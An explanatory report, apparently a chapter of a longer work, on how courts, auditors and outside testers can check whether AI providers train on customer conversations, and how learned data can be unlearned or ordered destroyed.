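A promise to delete can conflict with a legal duty to keep evidence. The New York Times and other publishers have sued OpenAI in a federal court in New York for using their articles without permission, and wanted ChatGPT's answers as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete and store them separately. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

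The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface without zero retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or interface customers with zero retention. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang formally lifted the order on 9 October with the agreement of both sides. The publishers could still access the logs OpenAI had already saved, and OpenAI had to keep preserving logs from accounts the publishers had flagged. For more than four months, OpenAI had kept copies of chats that users deleted. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that the court later compelled OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. The company removed identifying details first.

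The exemption shows the value of not storing data. A court can order a company to suspend its deletion schedule, but OpenAI had no stored conversations from its zero-retention customers to preserve. If a court ordered Apple to start recording requests, Apple would have to install different software on its servers, and iPhones would not send them requests until that software appeared in the public log. Contracts offer less protection, since Anthropic's terms allow it to retain whatever the law requires.

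The order did not permit OpenAI to reuse the logs for training. A company can obey both a preservation order and a learning restriction by storing the logs where neither the model nor the training team can reach them. Only a rule that required complete deletion would conflict with the court's order.

### Models that people run themselves

All these protections depend on a central operator that can sign a contract, separate its customers' data or open its servers to inspection. Some businesses would rather do without one. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that more companies are turning to open models to gain control of their data. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted by Global Security Mag, recommends running open-weight models locally when even 30 days of logs are unacceptable. His own firm does so for particularly sensitive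 work.

Running a model locally keeps the conversation away from an AI company, but it makes a restriction on learning harder to enforce. The person who controls the computer can save every conversation, build a memory store and fine-tune the weights, and the developer who published the model cannot see any of this. The developer could forbid these uses in the licence or ship the software with memory switched off, but a user can ignore the licence and change the setting.

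If the phone company runs an open model in its own building, it is still responsible for its customers' data. It could also run the model on hardware that supports attestation and let customers' devices check the software, as *OpenPcc* proposes for cloud services. But the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to purely personal activities, such as someone keeping a model for her own household. If she teaches the model everything her neighbours tell her, there is no provider to audit, and probably nobody knows enough about it to complain.

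## Testing whether a system has learned from its interactions

If a phone company says its agent keeps nothing from its conversations, a customer can test this only by talking to the agent. An auditor with the company's cooperation or a court order can read the agent's logs and examine its weights. An inspector can measure how much electricity the computers use without examining the software.

A test's true positive rate is the share of real violations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent systems it flags. If a test flags 67 of 100 companies that reuse conversations and 10 of 100 that do not, its true positive rate is 67 per cent and its false positive rate is 10 per cent. Lowering the score needed to flag a company catches more violators but also accuses more innocent companies. Researchers summarise this trade-off as the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that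 a randomly chosen violator scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent company. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Repeating a task

An outsider can give the agent the same problems repeatedly and see whether it improves. The answers have to be made up, so that the agent could not have got them from a manual or its original training. For example, the tester could ask which of four invented spare parts fits an invented handset, tell the agent the right answer, end the conversation, and ask again in a new one. An agent that retains nothing between conversations will be right about one time in four, however often the tester repeats this.

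An outside tester still needs a comparison, because the company may have released a new model that guesses better. Tablan and colleagues compared their agent with a version that remembered nothing between attempts, but an outsider cannot obtain one. Even a new account may use the same shared memory store and weights. Instead, the tester can write twice as many problems as she needs, randomly choose half to practise with the system, and then test the system on all of them. A model that guesses better would improve on both halves, whereas reuse of her conversations would improve results only on the practised half.

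Small gains take many trials to detect. If learning raises success from 25 to 40 per cent, a tester needs roughly 120 problems the system has practised and 120 it has not to detect the gain 80 per cent of the time, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

She should also ask the questions from a second account. If only the practising account improves, the agent probably keeps a separate memory for each customer, which the rule may allow. If both improve, the company shares what it learns between accounts, through a common store or through the weights. An improvement within minutes suggests the common store rather than the weights, because even Cursor's fast retraining took at least an hour and a half per round.

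### Canaries

A canary is a unique, made-up text used only as a marker. Developers first used canaries to check their own models. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes how an auditor inserts records with invented secrets into the training data, then tries to extract the secrets from the trained model. Because she wrote the records, she knows how often and when each one appeared. An outsider can plant canaries only by typing them into conversations, and does not know whether any reached a training set.

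A single canary repeated word for word is enough to show that the system retained it. A random 12-character code made of digits and the letters a to f has about 280 trillion possible values, so an agent that gives the right code to a different account did not guess it.

*ContextLeak* (2025) tested ways to reveal a canary in the context window, where retrieved notes end up. The tester can repeat the canary and let the model complete the answer that went with it, or tell the model to give one answer if it has seen the canary and a different answer if it has not. A tester who does not know what to look for can ask whether the model has seen any out-of-place text. With the phone company's agent, the question must also resemble the planted conversation closely enough for the search to retrieve it.

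Changes to a model's weights seldom give such clear evidence. Training once on a conversation may make the canary only slightly more probable. The tester therefore scores each canary by the probability the model gives it, and counts a hit when the score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester writes far more canaries than needed, plants a random selection and keeps the rest secret. If 1 per cent of the unplanted canaries pass, the test has a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

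Suppose she plants 200. If the model learned nothing, she should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 hits. The chance of getting k or more hits by luck is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(200, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(200 − j), summed from j = k to 200,

where C(200, j) is the number of ways to choose j canaries out of 200.

| Hits | Chance of at least this many if the model learned nothing |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 19 |
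| 7 | 1 in 230 |
| 12 | 1 in a million |

Three hits are therefore almost no evidence that the model trained on the canaries, but twelve would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The test can work even if it misses most of the canaries the model trained on. If it recognised only 6 per cent of them, 200 canaries would still produce about 12 hits. The tester has to choose the threshold before seeing the results, because someone who tries 20 thresholds may well find one that gives a suspicious result by chance.

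The formula also assumes that chance hits are independent. They won't be if all the canaries follow one template, because a model that happens to assign that template a high probability will score many of them highly. Canaries can also affect one another during training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* reports that adding canaries can greatly increase how much a model memorises, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) found that interference between canaries can weaken tests based on a single training run. These training effects can't falsely implicate a company that never trained on the canaries, but they make the number of hits a poor guide to how much the model remembers about real customers.

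### Testing for real messages

A customer who planted nothing may still want to know whether the company trained on her actual messages. Membership inference tries to answer this. The early versions relied on the fact that a model usually has a lower loss on text it has trained on. But a low loss may only mean that the text is ordinary, and any language model can predict most of "my SIM card will not activate". Stronger tests therefore train reference models, some with the text and some without it, and calculate

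Λ = p(loss | trained on the text) / p(loss | not trained on the text).

If the loss of the company's model is five times as likely among reference models that trained on the text, Λ is 5.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, to measure how well this works. Under normal training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. It rose to 0.797 for a smaller model trained ten times on the same data. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training data for one model, 287 were not, which would be a serious error rate in a legal case. Each test used 128 reference models, and training 128 copies of a large commercial model would cost far more than a customer or most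 regulators could pay.

Fine-tuning is closer to the phone company's situation, but *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reported AUCs below 0.6 for the existing tests it used for comparison. Many services also return only text, without the probabilities that most tests need. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that, with only text available, tests based on small changes of wording performed close to chance. On most of its datasets, its own text-only method did nearly as well as tests that use probabilities.

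Some earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that these papers often compared older texts from the training set with newer texts from outside it, so a test could succeed by detecting differences between the two periods. A tester would make the same mistake by comparing Monday's messages with messages from after the update. The lottery prevents this problem for canaries. Hayes and colleagues also found that longer texts and texts from late in training were often easier to detect, so a tester should plant long canaries and check for them soon after an update.

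### When training leaves no wording behind

Reinforcement learning from users' reactions, as at Cursor, affects how a model behaves more than what it can recite, so a test for memorised text may not detect it. *Behavioral Canaries*, by three Google researchers (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), presents a test for a provider that promises to learn from users' questions and ratings but not from the documents they upload.

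1. The tester uploads documents that contain a rare marker.
2. She asks questions about them and tells the model to include a meaningless string of capital letters if the marker is present.
3. She gives slightly better ratings to answers that contain the string.
4. When the provider releases an updated model, she measures whether the marker makes the string more probable.

If the provider trained on the documents, the model may have learned to connect the marker with the string. Chen and colleagues trained 50 small models in keeping with the promise and 50 in breach of it. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the test caught 67 per cent of the models trained in breach, with an AUC of 0.756. That percentage is rough, with an interval from 33 to 77 per cent. On a second set of documents, the test caught 60 per cent. Ordinary text canaries caught only 10 per cent at the same false positive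 rate, which is no better than guessing.

On average, the marker made the string only about 8 per cent more likely. Chen and colleagues put canaries in 1 per cent of the training examples, and found that the effect almost vanished at 0.1 per cent. In a training set of 31,000 examples, 1 per cent is about 310 conversations, which a determined tester could produce. But she would need four million a day if a service trained on all of the 400 million daily requests that Cursor reported in 2025. She also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a provider can withdraw.

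A positive result is less likely to be correct when violations are rare. If a test flags 67 per cent of providers that broke the promise and 10 per cent of those that kept it, and half of all providers broke it, 87 per cent of those flagged would be guilty. If only one in twenty broke it, about 26 per cent of those flagged would be guilty.

### Why a clean result does not prove compliance

Companies usually clean their data before training, and filters tend to remove random codes. Suppose the phone company trains on Monday's conversations after a filter has deleted 160 of the 200 canaries. If the test recognises 6 per cent of the remaining 40, the tester can expect 2.4 real hits, plus 1.6 chance hits among the deleted 160. Four hits would occur by luck about one time in seven even if the system had learned nothing, so she could not show that it had learned from the conversations.

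Paraphrasing can remove canaries even more effectively. To protect privacy, the company might have a model rewrite each conversation, so that "my reference is 4f9a07" becomes "the customer gave a reference number". This would remove every canary but keep the advice to check the address.

Testers can make canaries look like ordinary messages. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes having a language model write texts that resemble the real data but are still unique, and reports testing this on a model fine-tuned with the Enron emails. It also recommends putting the canaries into the training run for the model the company will release, which requires the company's help. The drawback of more natural canaries is that a model can more easily predict them without having trained on them.

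Even without any filtering, the behavioural test missed a third of the violators. If a tester thought a provider had a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, a negative result should lower that estimate only to 27 per cent. Repeating the test on the same model might not help much, because Chen and colleagues found that some violating models gave a strong signal while others looked just like the compliant ones. A company could also evade the test by excluding accounts that behave like testers, or by saving the conversations for a model it has not released yet.

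### Checking the company's records

An auditor can look for stored memory directly by asking for a list of every store the agent can read, searching those stores for canaries (unique strings planted in earlier conversations), and checking the retrieval log against the rule on what the agent may retrieve. She can also replay a conversation with the stores disconnected to see whether the answer changes. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of a weights file shows whether it has changed, but she needs training records to find out why.

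A data lineage record lists where each item in a training set came from, what permission covered it and which programs altered it. If a company rewrites a conversation before training on it, the entry for the new version should still point to the original.

A signed training log records the training computation. At regular intervals, the training software logs fingerprints of the current weights and of the batches used since the last entry, along with the settings and random seeds. The company signs each entry and deposits it with an outside party. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so if the company alters or removes an old entry, the fingerprint in the next entry will no longer match.

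The auditor can check this log by repeating part of the training. She loads the weights saved at one entry, applies the recorded batches in order and compares her result with the weights saved at the next entry. If the company had secretly added customer conversations to a batch, the gradient would have been different and the weights should not match. Chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next, so she has to accept small differences. The company might be able to hide a very small update among them.

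She can save money by checking a sample. Suppose the log divides the training into 100 stretches and the company falsified five of them. If she re-runs 20 at random, she has a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of the five, for about a fifth of the original computing cost. If the company falsified only one, her chance of including it is 20 per cent.

A successful re-run confirms that the recorded batches produced the recorded weights. The company could still have left several things out of the record:

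- a separate training run on computers the auditor does not know about;
- training on customer conversations before the first entry, so that the starting weights already contained the result;
- the true source of the data, if it labelled rewritten conversations as "synthetic" or used text from another model that it had trained on the logs;
- an adapter or a memory store.

The auditor can reduce the first two risks by requiring the log to start from an approved model and end with the exact file in service. False labels are harder to detect because the computation is correct.

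If the company has to erase conversations within a day, the auditor also cannot re-run a training step that used them. The company could keep only the conversations' fingerprints, and Monday's customer could then give the auditor an exact copy of hers to look up. But the search would miss her conversation if the company had changed even one comma before training on it.

### Measuring the computers

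In ordinary use, a model only runs forwards, from the question to the answer. Training adds a backward pass that calculates the gradient, followed by an update to the weights. These phases draw electricity in different patterns, which an inspector can measure without reading any conversations.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a processor for AI work. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models their classifier had not seen. Small adapter updates mixed with ordinary use were the hardest to detect. When the classifier had no examples of such mixtures, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent of cases. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during a weight update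 raised this to at least 98 per cent.

The processors also report their power use, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training on nine types of processor, with 98.2 per cent accuracy and a false positive rate of about 3 per cent. Accuracy fell to 43 per cent for the best-disguised training. This method needs no clamp, but the readings pass through software that the operator may control, so an inspector would need hardware that prevents tampering.

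Both methods require examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded an operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. In one day's recordings, the monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary answers. The shortest period lasted about five seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but nearly all of that time was idle. The half hour or so of ordinary answering is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour in a busy service.

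The operator could defeat this monitor by training while the inspector recorded the supposedly normal work. Adding 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely, and the monitor showed no sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to supervise the recording and to test the monitor with known training that closely resembles normal work. An alarm shows only that the processor did something undeclared, since the monitor also flagged non-AI programs and a training run that discarded every update. The experiment used one processor and a model with 168 million weights.

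A meter on a whole building would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a simulation in which five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The best disguise tested hid 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed 87 per cent of the runs. The disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same training result by 93 per cent.

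Network traffic is another signal, since chips that train one model together have to exchange gradients. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that traffic inside a server would distinguish training from ordinary use, because both may split the work among several chips. They also describe a network that carries data only from chips with a model's early layers to chips with its later layers. This would block the backward pass used in training, but it would probably need custom equipment, and they are unsure how easily an operator could get around it.

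### Small updates and memory notes

Learning from customers can take far less computing than the training runs that most of these proposals target. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. The phone company would therefore need about 10^18 operations to train a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. One modern AI chip could do that in under an hour. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposals to monitor large training runs often start at 10^25 operations, about ten million times as many.

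A building's meter would be unlikely to reveal a small training run or fine-tuning job. Kimpson and colleagues treated such jobs in their simulation as background that was present whether or not the operator was hiding a large run. A sensor on the right chip could detect the job, but the inspector would need one on every chip the company might use, including any it rented elsewhere.

An agent writes a memory note the same way it writes any reply, and saving the note adds only a few dozen bytes to a database, so neither the power use nor the network traffic would stand out from normal service.

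Power readings cannot show which data a system is being trained on, because training on a past conversation looks the same as training on text the company bought. Monitoring power use is therefore most useful for checking compliance with a rule that forbids all training on particular machines, such as those that serve a frozen model.

### Comparing the tests

| | Outsider | Auditor | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
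| Cost | Hundreds of conversations, or millions for a very large service | Expert time and the computing for re-runs | Sensors, site access and continuous monitoring |
| Confidential material the tester sees | None | Conversations, code and weights | Power or traffic readings |
| Error rates | 67% of violators caught with 10% false positives, in small models | 68% chance of catching five false stretches out of 100 by re-running 20 | All 188 hidden episodes caught and one false alarm in 8.8 hours, on one chip |
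| Stored memory and retrieval | Detectable if it affects replies | Detectable in every store the auditor knows about | Not detectable |
| Changed weights | Weak evidence, after release | Strong evidence for recorded runs | Training detectable, but not its data |

The error rates are not directly comparable, because they come from different tasks and the auditor's figure is a calculation about sampling. An outsider can test without warning, but an auditor or inspector normally needs access that the company knows about, so the company can prepare more easily. A company that wants to protect its customers' conversations from outsiders might accept power sensors more readily than an audit, but a regulator could learn nothing about its agent's notes from the sensors.

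### Employees and documents

Some evidence requires no technical test. To train on customer conversations, staff at the phone company normally have to export the logs, write a program to clean them and reserve computing time, and any of them could report it. Kimpson and colleagues mention whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as alternatives to sensors, though the inspector then has to trust the operator's employees. Goemans and colleagues point to legal protections for whistleblowers in the European Union and California.

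A regulator or court can also demand internal messages, code, data inventories and computing bills. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, national authorities can order a company to provide information and obtain access to its premises. An engineer's message that "Monday's support chats are in the new training set" would identify both the data and the model. These records could also reveal a memory store that no customer had noticed.

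These methods depend on people knowing what happened and leaving a record of it. If the company automates its training, very few employees may know which conversations it uses, and they may avoid discussing it in writing. A technical test can at least give investigators a reason to look. Twelve hits from 200 canaries would justify demanding records of who approved the training and which other customers it affected, which the test itself would not show.

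## Removing what was learned in breach of a rule

Suppose the phone company trained its support agent on Monday's conversation although the customer had refused permission. When an employee discovers the mistake, the company deletes the transcript. The deletion does not change the agent's answers, because the model stopped using the transcript when training ended.

### Why deleting the log does not undo the training

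The company might try to subtract what the conversation added to the weights, but this fails even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards a number in the data. The customer's conversation has the number 4, so the weight moves to 2. The next conversation, which the company is allowed to use, has the number 10, so the weight moves from 2 to 6. Without the customer's conversation, the weight would have moved from 0 to 5. Subtracting the 2 that her conversation added gives 4 instead of 5, because her conversation also reduced the next step from 5 to 4.

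A real model has billions of weights and is trained over many thousands of steps, each of which depends on all earlier ones. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues identify this dependence as a main obstacle to unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Training also takes data in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights.

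The available remedies run roughly from mild to drastic.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | The transcript, and the chance of training on it again | Very little |
| Return to an earlier version | Everything the model learned after that version | All lawful learning since then |
| Retrain in part | The conversation's influence, if the company prepared for this | Computing time and some accuracy |
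| Approximate unlearning | The model's tendency to use the material, perhaps only for a while | Some computing and some accuracy |
| Destroy the model | The whole model | The product built on it |

Deleting the transcript first can make the other remedies harder. Most approximate methods need the text to identify what to remove, and partial retraining requires knowing where in the training data the text was. The company would do better to cut off the agent's and the training team's access to the transcript, repair the model, and then delete the transcript.

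### Rolling back a model that keeps changing

The company can return to an earlier version only if it saved a copy from before it trained on the conversation. If the model changes twice a year, the company may have to withdraw one release. Cursor's programming model can change every five hours. Under European data protection law, a company generally has a month to answer a deletion request. If it takes 30 days, a model changing every five hours can go through 144 versions, each built on the one before.

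Going back would discard 144 rounds of learning from everyone else. The company could repeat those rounds without the customer's conversation, but only if it had kept all the other data. Even then, the conversations in those rounds would be partly shaped by hers, because they took place with versions of the agent that had already learned from her.

A company could avoid most of this by holding each conversation for 30 days before training on it, which would give customers time to object. Cursor's method depends on fresh data, so it doesn't allow such a delay.

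### Retraining one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by limiting in advance what each record can influence. They divide the training data into shards and train one model on each, with no exchange between the models. Every model receives each new question, and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. To remove a record, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

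The company can also train each shard's model on one slice of data at a time, saving a copy of the model before adding each slice. To delete a record, it can then restart from the last copy saved before that record was added. For a single deletion, slicing speeds up retraining by at most 1.5 times on average.

The result meets a strict definition of unlearning. Because training is random, Bourtoule and colleagues compare all the models it could produce. Training on a record and then unlearning it must produce each possible model with the same probability as never training on it.

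With S equal shards and k deletions spread at random, the expected share of the data that the company has to retrain on is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k,

ignoring the few deleted records themselves. With 20 shards, this is 1 − (19/20)^k. One deletion requires retraining on 5 per cent of the data, ten on about 40 per cent, and fifty on about 92 per cent.

A service that receives requests every day therefore gains little unless it retrains often. Suppose the phone company has 20 shards and receives ten requests a day.

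| Retraining schedule | Requests handled each time | Share retrained each time | Total over 30 days, in full trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 10 | 40% | 12.0 |
| Every five days | 50 | 92% | 5.5 |
| Once | 300 | Almost 100% | 1.0 |

Without shards, these schedules would take 30, 6 and 1 full trainings. Sharding saves a lot on the daily schedule and almost nothing on the others. Collecting requests for a month and retraining everything once still requires the least training, but the customer's conversation would keep influencing the agent for up to a month after her request.

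More shards would speed up retraining, but each model would have less data to learn from. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points with more than 20 shards, even on simple tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, they retrained 4.63 times as fast on shopping records after 8 deletion requests, and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers after 18. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining after 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast, and the correct category was among the system's five best guesses 19 percentage points less often.

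They argue that few people ask for deletion. Figures from Google's handling of "right to be forgotten" requests suggested a rate of about one request per million records. The savings last until requests exceed about three times the number of shards. With 20 shards, that limit is about 60 requests, which a company with 100 million conversations would reach at a rate of less than one per million.

Bourtoule and colleagues experimented with models that sort things into categories. A chatbot built this way would have to run 20 language models for every answer. A design that needs less computation would start from one base model trained on lawful data and store what the chatbot learned from customers in 20 small adapters, which the company could retrain separately. Bourtoule and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained image model cut the loss of accuracy to about 4 points with ten shards,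 but they did not test language models.

### Approximate unlearning

If the company did not use shards, it can try to train the conversation out of the finished model. A simple method uses the loss

L = L_keep − λ L_forget,

where L_keep measures the model's errors on material it should retain, L_forget measures its errors on the customer's conversation, and λ sets the balance between them. Lowering L makes the model worse at reproducing the conversation while limiting the damage elsewhere. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal calculations when it meets the unwanted material. Both cost far less than full retraining, but neither guarantees that the model ends up as if it had never seen the conversation.

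Researchers test these methods by training the model a little further and checking whether the removed material returns. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes removing hazardous biological knowledge from a model with 7 billion weights. Nearly all of it returned after 200 further training steps of eight examples each. None of the methods tested in the paper withstood this training.

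*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that further training restored about 27 percentage points of accuracy on the removed subjects after unlearning with RMU, and 30 after unlearning with a variant of it. Some other models recovered little, but only because the unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

If a model can recall deleted facts after further training that included them, it may have learned them again rather than kept them in its weights. A better test is to remove a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them and question it about the rest. Deeb and Roger ran this test in 2024. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), leading methods allowed recovery rates above 88 per cent. Since the retraining did not include the facts in the questions, the model must have kept much of that knowledge.

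Whether a removed behaviour or text returns depends heavily on the amount of further training. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a model showed a removed behaviour in 2 to 3 per cent of tests after retraining on ten examples, and in 88.3 per cent after retraining on 25. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a model treated with the unlearning method RMU was trained for ten passes over a mixture of deleted and retained text. It then scored 0.999 on a measure where higher scores mean more recovery, while models treated with two other methods scored 0.820 and 0.752. But the mixture contained the deleted text itself, and training on indirect material recovered little.

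Compressing a model by rounding its weights can also bring back removed material without any new training. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.23 to 0.21, rounding to 0.2 erases the change, because both values round to the same number. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that rounding weights to 4 bits can restore much of the removed information.

A newer method withstands some of these tests. In *RepSelect* (2026), neither compression nor further training on harmless text raised the probability of the removed answers by more than 0.1 points. Training on material chosen to restore the knowledge had a stronger effect. The method may therefore help a company that controls its model to prevent accidental recovery, but it offers less protection for a published model that anyone can retrain.

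Most of these studies removed dangerous knowledge or a general habit, not one customer's conversation. A model may have learned dangerous biology from thousands of texts but seen the customer's address only once. The address might be easier to remove, but because the model would have learned it less strongly, it would also be harder to measure whether the removal had worked.

The results are most worrying for services that retrain continually, because *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* warns that even harmless, unrelated training can undo unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* proposes that a provider save the change in weights that removed the material and apply it again after each update. A provider that updated as often as Cursor would have to do this nearly five times a day for every past deletion. It would also be keeping data derived from the conversation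 that the model is supposed to forget. Each removal can also damage the model, and *FIT to Forget* describes an attack in which someone posing as an ordinary user sends a burst of deletion requests to degrade it.

### Why an outsider cannot easily confirm removal

The customer could ask the agent for her own address, but she could not tell from a refusal whether the company had removed the address from the weights, trained the agent to refuse such questions, or installed a filter that blocks the address. The filter would be especially easy to build, because she has to identify the information she wants deleted.

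Inspecting a model's weights would not show whether it had been trained on a particular conversation. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training on the same data can produce different weights, and that training on different data can produce the same weights. Membership inference, which tests statistically whether particular data was used in training, is too weak to rule out training on one short conversation.

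A better test compares the unlearned model with a reference model trained on everything except the deleted material. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends retraining both models on that material with the same budget. If the unlearned model consistently relearns it faster, some trace probably remained. High accuracy after unlimited retraining wouldn't show this, since any capable model could learn the material from scratch. An outsider would need the deleted material, the weights and an expensive reference model, and the company could build a misleading reference model by leaving the disputed conversation in its training data.

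Retraining a model without the conversation is easier to audit than approximate unlearning, because an auditor can check the retraining against a signed training log. For approximate unlearning, such a log would show that the company ran the procedure, but not that it worked. Even if it did work, the next update or compression of the model could undo it.

### Orders to destroy the model

A regulator can avoid these problems by requiring the company to destroy the model. Lawyers call this a model deletion order or algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz (2024) traces the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) use of such orders to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC ordered the deletion of algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data.

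The case against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, is closer to a learning restriction because the company reused what its customers had given it. According to the FTC's complaint, between September 2017 and August 2019 Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to create four datasets for developing face recognition. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* recounts that the company also kept photos and videos from people who had deactivated their accounts.

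The 2021 settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with the users' biometric information, which the FTC's final order calls "Affected Work Product". The company also had to delete the face embeddings it had computed without users' consent. The law firm Weil notes that the reporting and compliance duties last for twenty years. The FTC imposed no fine because it cannot seek civil penalties for a first offence under the general consumer protection law it used.

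In March 2022, the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children. The companies had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. They had to delete the data, destroy any models or algorithms derived from it, and pay a $1.5 million penalty. The penalty was possible because the case fell under the separate children's privacy law. Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* counted this as the third such demand. In 2023, the FTC placed similar requirements on the camera maker Ring, the education platform Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

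The FTC relies heavily on companies' own statements to confirm deletion. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, describes a consent order under which a company had to confirm deletion in writing under penalty of perjury. The company could keep information that another law or court required it to preserve, but had to describe that information and identify the legal requirement. Lying in such a statement is a crime, which gives managers a strong reason to be careful. Former users can read the published complaint and order, but cannot check what the company destroyed.

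A 2026 case shows how little may become public about such deletions. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The certificate became known because Reuters saw a copy. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the deletion came twelve years after the transfer.

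The settlement bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle data and carries no fine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, it does not require a continuing compliance programme. FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the announcement that data and algorithm deletion "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open, Law360 reported. The FTC has also set aside a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr, which Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets as a sign of a lighter approach to AI. Model deletion is still legally possible, but companies have less reason to expect it than they did in 2023.

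For a model that retrains every five hours, the words "in whole or in part" could cover all 144 versions that followed the unlawful conversation. A company that had adapted an open model could destroy its own versions and start again from the original, but one that had used the conversation early in training its main model could lose years of work. A regulator may hesitate to impose such a loss over one conversation or even a thousand.

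### What Canada's commissioners accepted from OpenAI

Canadian regulators faced this choice with ChatGPT. On 6 May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the findings of a joint investigation begun three years earlier. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI told the commissioners that it could not reverse the training because the influence of each piece of data had spread through the weights, and that it had no record of which data had changed which weights. When someone asked for deletion, OpenAI put verified details such as the person's name on a blocklist. Filters then kept those details out of ChatGPT's answers and future training. When someone asked for a correction, OpenAI might try to fine-tune the model, and would use the blocklist if that failed.

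The commissioners found that these measures did not give people an adequate way to correct or delete their information in the two models. OpenAI acted only when it could verify that the information belonged uniquely to the person asking, for example through an email address or telephone number, so someone with a common name might get no help. Canadian privacy law has no explicit general right to deletion, but people can withdraw consent, and companies must not keep personal information longer than they need it.

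OpenAI said it would delete the associated conversations within 30 days, with some exceptions, if a user deleted her account or turned off her chat history. It kept the conversations it used for training for up to three years, after filtering out personal identifiers and separating them from user accounts. That separation protects a user's privacy, but it would also make her conversation harder to find if she later wanted it removed.

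The commissioners recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models on Canadians' personal information that it had collected without consent, or show why it could not. They also wanted OpenAI to keep such information out of future models. OpenAI disagreed with the findings but described new safeguards, including a tool that masks personal information before training. OpenAI also now prompts ChatGPT to search the web for current facts when it answers questions about someone who has asked for a correction.

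The four offices drew different conclusions from these changes.

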